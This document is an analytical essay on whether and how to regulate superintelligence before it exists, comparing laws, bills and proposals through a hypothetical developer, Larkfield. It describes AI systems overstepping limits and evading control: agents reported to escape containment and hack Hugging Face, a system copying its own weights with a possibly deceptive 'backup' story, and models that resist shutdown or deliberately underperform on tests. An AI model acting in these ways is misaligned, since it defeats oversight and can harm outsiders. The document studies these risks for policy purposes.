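The argument therefore depends on the first three premises. People may survive the first serious failure and learn from it if many systems have similar abilities and none could overcome the rest, but they may not if one system gets far ahead. A gradual loss of control could also be irreversible, but it would give people more time to notice their mistakes.

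The phrase "one try" is also too optimistic in one respect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dangerous misalignment might first appear in a later, more powerful system, so success with the first would not end the danger. If developers build ten such systems in succession and have an independent 95% chance of being right about each, the chance that they are wrong about at least one is about 40%.

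A good record also cannot settle how large the risk is. One forecaster might give a 1% chance of disaster from the first system able to take over, and another might give 30%. Both would expect no takeover before that system exists, so years without a takeover would not show which forecaster is better at predicting one.

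## The case for setting rules before such systems exist

If one mistake about a very capable system could be impossible to undo, people have a reason to agree on rules for such systems before anyone builds one. A baker who may one day have to give his accountant access to his bank account faces a small version of this problem. He can't be sure what she would do with it. A fraudulent transfer takes a minute and the money may never come back, while his bank needs two weeks to set up a rule that large payments require two signatures. He might suddenly fall ill and have to give her access before then, so he would be wise to set up the rule now.

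The argument about AI runs the same way:

1. Nobody can foresee a superintelligence's conduct well enough to rely on the forecast.
2. Some mistakes about it would be irreversible.
3. Institutions may act more slowly than AI progresses.
4. Nobody knows when a superintelligence will arrive.
5. So rules that are meant to prevent irreversible mistakes have to exist beforehand.

The conclusion also depends on rules written now doing more good than harm. The baker's rule imposes little burden, and he knows which theft it would stop. Much of the disagreement over early AI rules is about whether those rules share these advantages.

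### What each premise depends on

The first premise depends less on Vinge's Principle than on two problems. It is hard to find out what aim a trained network has acquired, and a good record is weak evidence about a patient system. The principle alone does not support the premise, because someone who knew a system's aims and competence could still predict the result with confidence. If researchers learned to read aims reliably from the weights, the premise would lose much of its support, even though nobody could foresee the system's moves.

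A decisive strategic advantage would make a mistake irreversible, but an engineered virus or a gradual loss of control could do permanent damage without one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish existential catastrophes, which allow no recovery, from those that allow eventual recovery, even if they affect a tenth of the world's population. They point out that learning from failure is, by definition, impossible after an existential catastrophe. After the other kind, legislators could still write better rules, though only after terrible harm.

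An intelligence explosion would make the third premise almost certainly true, but it may be true without one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" while policy was "moving very slowly", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. If software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, it will grow sixteenfold in 18 months without any acceleration.

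The case for setting rules early therefore holds even without an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker. If progress stays at today's pace, legislators will probably see several intermediate systems before a superintelligence and can amend their rules as they learn from each one. They still have to start early, and if progress speeds up tenfold, they also have to finish early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

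Acting early has a well-known drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

His example of early ignorance was a British royal commission on the motor car, which met in the first decade of the twentieth century and thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Leaded petrol shows how slow a late change can be. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

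The case for early rules rests on the premise that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's conduct, but if so, it is unclear how anybody can know which rules to write. One reply is that people can know some of the dangers without being able to predict the conduct. For instance, a system with almost any aim may have a reason to resist being shut down, an example of instrumental convergence, so people have a reason to protect its shutdown mechanism.

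Changing the rules after a superintelligence exists could also be harder than it was with earlier technologies such as cars, because the system might resist an attempt to change its aims.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, and to prefer choices that let them discover errors quickly and correct them easily. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His advice favours going ahead in small steps with most technologies, but holding off on a step that nobody could reverse.

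### How far behind a law would start

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, once progress reached ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If a legislature passed a law at that point and it took effect 18 months later, about 15 years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen before the law applied.

That figure assumes that progress is already ten times as fast when the legislature acts. The table gives the result for other cases.

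| Pace during the 18 months | Progress before the law starts, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.5 |
| Twice as fast as today | 3 |
| Same as today at first, then accelerating as in Chan and colleagues' model | About 4 |
| Ten times as fast as today throughout | 15 |

In the third row, the legislature passes the law on the day AI research becomes fully automatic. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. About 11 doublings therefore fit into 18 months, compared with just over four years at today's pace. This result is fragile because doublings in the model become infinitely fast after about 19 months, so the model must fail before then.

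The 15-year figure amounts to 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain in efficiency, and progress would probably reach some limit first. A more cautious reading is that a law passed in the middle of an explosion would take effect after most of it was over. But if the law already existed and a regulator could activate it in two weeks, even progress at ten times today's pace would add only what now takes 20 weeks.

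### How much warning forecasts have given

Legislators can't reliably time a law to take effect just before a superintelligence arrives, because they don't know when that will be. Suppose they need three years to write, pass and start a law, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a superintelligence arrives within three years and a 50% chance that it arrives within six. If they begin today, the law has a 20% chance of coming too late, and waiting three years to begin raises that chance to 50%.

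This calculation depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

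| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
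| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but even he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. A legislature that had timed a law to his forecast would have been more than three years late.

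The misses are less damning than the same number of independent errors would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A single surprise could have produced many of the errors, and his forecasts improved once he corrected for it.

Some forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%.

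Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Their forecasting record is good evidence that careful forecasts of AI's abilities may be years too slow, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will change the world outside the tests.

### Preparing now and acting on evidence

How much certainty people need before they act depends on what the action costs. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence arrives before legislators could finish a rule that they begin only after a clear warning. Let *H* be the harm that an earlier rule would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost of having the rule early. Acting early is worthwhile if

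*pH* > *C*.

Chan and colleagues propose keeping *C* low by having governments make preparations and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges. A conditional rule is a duty set in advance that takes effect when somebody observes a stated sign, such as a system reaching a capability threshold. Until then, it requires little more than writing the rule and watching for the sign, so even someone who thinks *p* is small can support it.

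Some preparations take years, so people have to start them before there is a sign that they are needed. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

The sign may be hard to read. Even an ideal observer might need to see two thirds of the run-up to an explosion before she could distinguish it from steady growth, and Chan and colleagues admit that defining an explosion precisely is tricky. However, a rule can use a cruder sign that appears before acceleration is proven, such as the share of research that AI systems do without people, though this would produce some false alarms. A false alarm would cause an unnecessary slowdown, but people could end it once they recognised the mistake.

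Companies might also manipulate the sign. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that laboratories could try to "game" the benchmarks in a regulation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Using several signs and letting outsiders check them would make this harder, though a system that deliberately underperformed in tests could still stay below a capability threshold.

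Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. Waiting doesn't remove this danger, because a legislature that had prepared nothing would probably grant emergency powers in a hurry, with less time to limit them.

### Prohibition until somebody shows it is safe

Under a conditional rule, companies may continue until a warning sign appears, whereas under a prohibition nobody may build a superintelligence until its supporters have made the case for it. The best-known proposal for a prohibition is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for one until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that people can develop superintelligence safely. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed it along with more than 800 other prominent figures, and describes it in *The Case for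 Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI.

Browne compares building superintelligence with the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead because their calculations showed this was extremely unlikely. He argues that nobody has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and that leading AI scientists see no technical means of controlling it.

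Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, TIME, September 2026). Aguirre also favours a prohibition but would allow powerful AI tools, as long as they don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Such tools could provide many of the expected benefits, so a ban would mean giving up less.

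Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove that a superintelligence is safe without first building one. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argues that a ban would require an officially approved place to build it. He says this would give a group of governments, which already have armies and police, control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

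Supporters can reply that the statement requires scientific consensus, not proof, and that researchers can gather evidence from weaker systems. That evidence may not carry over to a superintelligence, so scientists might never reach a consensus. But if building a superintelligence is the only way to find out whether it is safe, and a mistake would be irreversible, that is a reason not to build one. A government project would be as dangerous as a private one, so a consistent ban would cover both.

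Another worry is that a ban would give governments too much power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. This is a reasonable answer for a ban on one line of research, but it would be less reassuring if enforcement required close surveillance of ordinary computers.

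Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that governments can enforce a ban now because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The data centres that house these chips use as much power as small cities and are easy to see by satellite. This argument depends on how much computing power a superintelligence needs.

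Miotti concedes that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every 4.5 months, it falls about 250-fold in three years. This supports his case for acting soon, but it also means a ban enforced through data centres would become steadily harder to maintain unless it also slowed research on algorithms.

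### A pause while experts still disagree

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion because experts have not settled several fundamental debates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a number he says reflects these open debates and isn't meant to be precise. He doesn't think experts will settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause in AI development now.

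People can end a pause if the evidence turns out to be reassuring, but they can't undo an extinction. This is the best reply to the objection that ignorance doesn't favour any particular policy, and that someone equally unsure could choose to go ahead.

This reply fails if a pause would also be permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of little funding, because rapid progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart. Wolajacy also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

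Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares this fear to that of someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence would be so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. Her reply is convincing about a permanent halt, and Wolajacy's own argument allows that chips would keep improving during a winter, which would make AI cheaper to restart. But a delay of ten or twenty years is still possible, and it would matter a great deal to people who might otherwise have lived to see the benefits.

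A pause also needs enough participants. Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, said in Davos that he would support one if other companies and countries joined in. But according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, there is no sign that companies can or will arrange this themselves. That is a reason for governments to arrange it, and some politicians agree. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give society time to prepare.

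### Resilience and better institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much less of the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

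Todd's scorecard partly supports them, because AI passed its tests much sooner than forecasters expected but had no large effect on GDP or jobs. Resilience also doesn't depend on predicting a system's aims. A hospital that can run without its computers for a week is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system.

An objection to relying on resilience is that the argument for early rules concerns mistakes from which people could not recover. A hospital's emergency plan, for example, would not help against a system that could overcome all opposition. Slow adoption is also little reassurance if an AI company's own systems are the danger, because the company can start using them at once.

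Even so, better defences can prevent some attacks from becoming irreversible, for example by stopping a pandemic early, and can make a decisive strategic advantage harder to gain. Hospitals, vaccine factories and courts take years to improve, so anyone who favours resilience also has reason to start before a superintelligence exists. Kapoor and his colleagues disagree with Miotti more about what to do early than about whether to act early.

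### The case for waiting

Some people would rather have no special rules until the dangers are clearer. They can point out that early rules may turn mistakes into law. The royal commission worried about dust, and a legislature in 2020 would probably not have written rules for AI agents that run commands on a computer. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting review dates or making rules expire unless renewed. These measures work less well for a treaty, which many countries would have to renegotiate.

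Early rules may also favour incumbents, because a large company can afford lawyers and audits that would ruin a small one. The usual answer is to apply the rules only to the most capable systems, which few companies can afford to build. Having no rules also favours some companies over others. In June 2026, when the American government was deciding case by case who could use the most advanced models, investors and executives told Axios they wanted rules instead. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

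The most serious drawback is delay. If AI could cure diseases, people would die waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of just over 8 billion. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

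For Irving, who puts the total risk at about 50%, a year of careful work could easily achieve the required reduction. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, no delay could, because the total risk is smaller than that reduction. People can therefore disagree about waiting solely because they estimate the total risk differently. The benefit of waiting also depends on how the year is used, since a delay without safety research might reduce the risk very little.

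Katja Grace thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her claim holds if the chance of catastrophe is more than very small and the rules would reduce it. A badly designed rule could do harm without providing any protection, for example by slowing safety research or pushing development into a country with weaker safeguards.

Waiting for better evidence also requires a way to get it. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the evidence about automated AI research exists only inside the companies. So even someone who wants to wait has a reason to support one early rule, a duty to report.

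The evidence might also come from an accident. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that officials often dismissed researchers' warnings as hypothetical, and that some experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act. In the incident that prompted the article, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 internal AI agents, which it meant to keep apart. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

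Waiting for accidents before setting rules is reasonable if the early ones are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. An intelligence explosion would make both conditions less likely to hold, and a patient system would try not to cause any early accidents.

### Whether "before" is already ending

All these positions assume that some time is left. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their most powerful internal models. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, the sources described the models as difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in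 internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to limited groups, or stop training more powerful models.

The report is evidence of what well-placed people believe. Without published test results, outsiders can't judge how hard the models are to control or whether the doubters are a majority. The report also doesn't show that either company has a superintelligence, since a system can be dangerous at hacking and still fall short of the best humans in other work.

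It is already too late to set some rules before the systems they would cover exist. Anthropic said in August that it was using an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover Model 2. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also internal, so keeping a system inside a company does not by itself protect outsiders.

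Irving expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. If a legislature started work in December 2026, took 18 months to pass a law and gave companies another 18 months to comply, the law would take effect in December 2029. By his estimate, it might be too late more than a year before then.

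## Rules that work without a forecast of behaviour

A bank's rule that large payments need two signatures protects a baker whatever his accountant is planning. The bank only has to see the size of a payment and can apply the rule without knowing her aims or guessing her next move. Some proposed rules for AI systems also depend only on facts that people can observe. Others require people to predict what the system would do, which they may be unable to do for a system more capable than they are.

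| Rule | What somebody has to know for it to work |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | What the company has already observed |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Whether the company keeps its promises, or whether its safeguards are good enough |
| Thresholds | Whether the system has reached a stated level |
| Licences | Whether the developer's evidence meets a standard |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, after it has happened |
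| A power to stop a system | That the danger is close, and that switching the system off would still work |
| Limits on pace | How fast capability or computing power is growing |
| Prohibition by treaty | Whether anybody is building a forbidden system |

To compare these rules, suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a system that writes and repairs software. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Larkfield has revenue of $6 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. The system solves all 200 problems in the company's hacking test, including some that Larkfield's evaluators can't solve. Staff already use it for research, and Larkfield plans to release it in three months. Then an engineer finds that the system has copied its own weights to a rented server. Nobody has been harmed. The system's output describes the copy as a backup, and the evaluators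 can't tell whether this is true.

### The laws and bills

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that would apply to a company like Larkfield, while Congress has only proposals. The dates below for the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals.

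| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
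| AI Act, European Union | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, revised since July | Independent verification; emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, announced on 3 December | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators, safety standards and limits on pace |

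None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### Telling the authorities what happened

Disclosure requires the least foresight, because the company only reports what it has seen. SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But Larkfield might not have to report the copied weights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws' definitions of an incident refer to actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover a model that deceives its developer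 to evade controls. Nobody has been hurt at Larkfield, so the duty to report may depend on whether the backup story was a lie, which the evaluators can't determine.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would count any theft of model weights or loss of control as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An engineer can see from a server log that the weights have moved, so the company would have to report the incident without first determining the system's motives.

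Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI for their own research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest reporting the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of efficiency gains, and how a company decides to expand a system's internal use. Larkfield could report all of this without predicting a system's behaviour.

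A fine also has to be large enough to matter. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about an hour and a half of Larkfield's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larkfield could owe up to $180 million.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

A company can report only what it notices and may prefer not to look hard, so several of the texts provide for outside checks. Larkfield is big enough to count as a "very large" developer under the July FRONTIER Act, which sets the threshold at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would need a yearly compliance audit and would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

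These two checks require different knowledge. The compliance auditor has to find out whether Larkfield did what it promised in its framework, such as restricting access to the weights. She can do this without understanding the system. The verification organisation has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a forecast that even Larkfield's own evaluators, who know the system best, can't make with confidence.

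The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements to the American nuclear regulator's practice of keeping resident inspectors at power stations. An evaluator at Larkfield could read the server logs on the day the weights moved and object before staff gave the system more access, whereas an inspector who visited once a year would learn of the move months later.

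Some companies already give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluation group METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI agreed in November to host assessors from four organisations, but reserves the right to redact confidential information and request publication delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A company can end a voluntary arrangement if the findings become awkward. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that a law should require independent monitors at all companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

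Access is of little use without enough people to use it. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the records people at Anthropic read each week cover about 0.0001% of its AI agents' activity, or less. If reviewers picked one record in a million at random, they would have only a 0.1% chance of finding misconduct spread over 1,000 records. In practice, automatic monitors choose what people see, which improves the odds but makes the reviewers dependent on the monitors.

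### Rules with a threshold

A conditional rule reserves this attention for the systems that seem to need it. The simplest thresholds are based on computing power. The FRONTIER Act's July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which includes Larkfield's model because it used three times that number. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

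Anyone with access to the training records can check such a number, and the system can't change it by behaving well. But it becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every 4.5 months, then after about seven months a rival could match Larkfield's model using only 10²⁶ operations and escape the rule. The July bill would let officials raise the computing threshold to keep up with the technology, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. The EU's law handles this better, because the Commission can also designate a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

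Rules can set thresholds on capability directly, such as a score on a hacking test. These thresholds follow the danger more closely but depend on the test. A test can still be useful when a system solves every problem in it. If the rule applies at 150 problems out of 200, Larkfield's perfect score triggers it, however much more the system could do. But the test can't support a second, stricter rule for systems twice as capable, because they would also score 200.

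Capability tests also fail if a system deliberately does badly, and tests of its aims are no more reliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company safety policies are the longest-running trial of conditional rules. Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, tied safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

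Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. It also said that capability levels were more ambiguous than expected, because its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed one. The company kept some thresholds and promised regular risk reports. METR reviewed the August report and said it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress.

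One remaining threshold covers what the policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", whether the company observes it or expects it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

The declaration did not lead to a pause, because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Later in November, the company told Axios that it might slow down or hold models back, but the decision remained its own. In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that month, critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the critics accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving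 AI while racing to build it first.

Anthropic's point about rivals is a reasonable objection to pausing alone, but it also supports a law that binds the rivals. It doesn't explain why the company couldn't have kept a promise to pause if others did the same. The critics' case is strongest on enforcement. Anthropic wrote the rule, measured its own progress and could change the consequences, so the promise lasted only as long as the company found it sensible.

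The trigger worked better than the duty. Because the policy counted expected acceleration, Anthropic could declare the threshold met before the evidence was conclusive. However, this kind of trigger relies on a forecast, and the company making the forecast has the most to lose from a false alarm. METR's disagreement over the August report is a good reason to give an outsider the same data.

### Who has to prove what

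When no test can settle whether a system is dangerous, whether it can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. The evaluators are uncertain about Larkfield's system, so Larkfield can release it if the government has to show that it is dangerous, but not if Larkfield has to show that it is safe.

Drug regulation can work without a correct forecast. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. She only had to recognise that the company hadn't shown the drug was safe. She had not predicted that it would cause severe birth defects, as it did in thousands of children in other countries.

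The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers mostly put the burden of justification on the government. In the July version, a company can demand a hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce must justify an order against it. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The EU's law shifts the burden more narrowly, by presuming that a model that crosses the computing threshold poses systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

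Moving the burden of proof doesn't improve the evidence. Larkfield might ask its system to write the safety case, and the regulator's staff might be even less able to find a flaw in it than Larkfield's evaluators. If nobody can safely test what a system would do when given a real chance to escape control, the standard may be impossible to meet honestly, in which case the rule would be a ban in practice. Supporters of the rule can accept this, since developers would then have a strong reason to build systems that are easier to check. The argument is weaker for a modest system with large benefits, because an impossible standard would keep that system off the market too.

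### Licences

A licence requires the developer to meet the burden of proof before release. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so Larkfield could not release its model in three months just because nobody had objected.

Some rules that look like licences require much less. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal that would forbid companies to deploy a covered model unless they took part in federal testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. It is easy to verify that a company took part, but taking part does not mean the model passed. New York's legislature went further in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it passed a version of the RAISE Act that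 would bar releases that pose certain risks. The law that takes effect in January relies on frameworks and reports instead.

A licensing office has to be able to judge applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate can bind developers only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, allows. It suggests that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors. An understaffed office might approve any application it couldn't fault, which would shift the burden of proof back to the government.

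Larkfield's staff are already using the system, so a licence required only for release would not cover it, just as it would not cover Anthropic's internal Model 2. For a very capable system, the important permission is the one to train it or use it internally.

### Liability after harm

Liability seems to need no forecast from the government, because a court acts only after somebody has been harmed. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included liability for developers, and that the state bills that followed left liability out. The SAFE AI Act would bring it back by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

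Suppose the copy on the rented server breaks into a hospital's computers. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital would have to show that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care, and Larkfield could answer that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The more unpredictable the system, the stronger this defence. A rule that makes the developer pay for unintended harm, whether or not it was foreseeable, removes the defence and leaves the forecasting to the company that chose to take the risk.

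Liability gives a company the right incentive only while the company can pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a release would earn the company $2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But if the company's total assets are worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, less than the $2 billion it would earn. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers would cover. If no court would survive a catastrophe, liability could not compensate anyone, and the threat of it would not deter the company.

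### A standing power to stop a system

A government can also keep the power to intervene once a danger appears. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a July bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability if its system could cause catastrophic harm.

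The July FRONTIER Act sets out such a power in more detail. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's maximum for breaking its reporting rules.

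These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they make a forecast necessary again. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Larkfield's copied weights are a warning sign, but officials might struggle to show that any particular disaster is foreseeable. If the evaluators still do not understand the system after a year, another 90 days may not be enough to support the fresh finding.

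A looser power lets a government act fast without a detailed statute, but it creates uncertainty. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties asked what legal authority and technical evaluations the decision relied on (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Ten days before the controls, an executive order had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps amount to a licensing regime. Investors complained about the uncertainty that month.

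Stopping also has to be physically possible. An order to Larkfield would shut down the machines Larkfield controls, but not a copy on a server that nobody has found, so the power to order a shutdown is most useful before a copy of the system can leave those machines. Chan and colleagues suggest running some evaluations on networks with no outside connection, and agreeing with data centres in advance on how to pause particular AI research jobs.

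### Limits on the pace

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in trying to keep AI capabilities at a level evaluators can assess. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that it would let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources they use for development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

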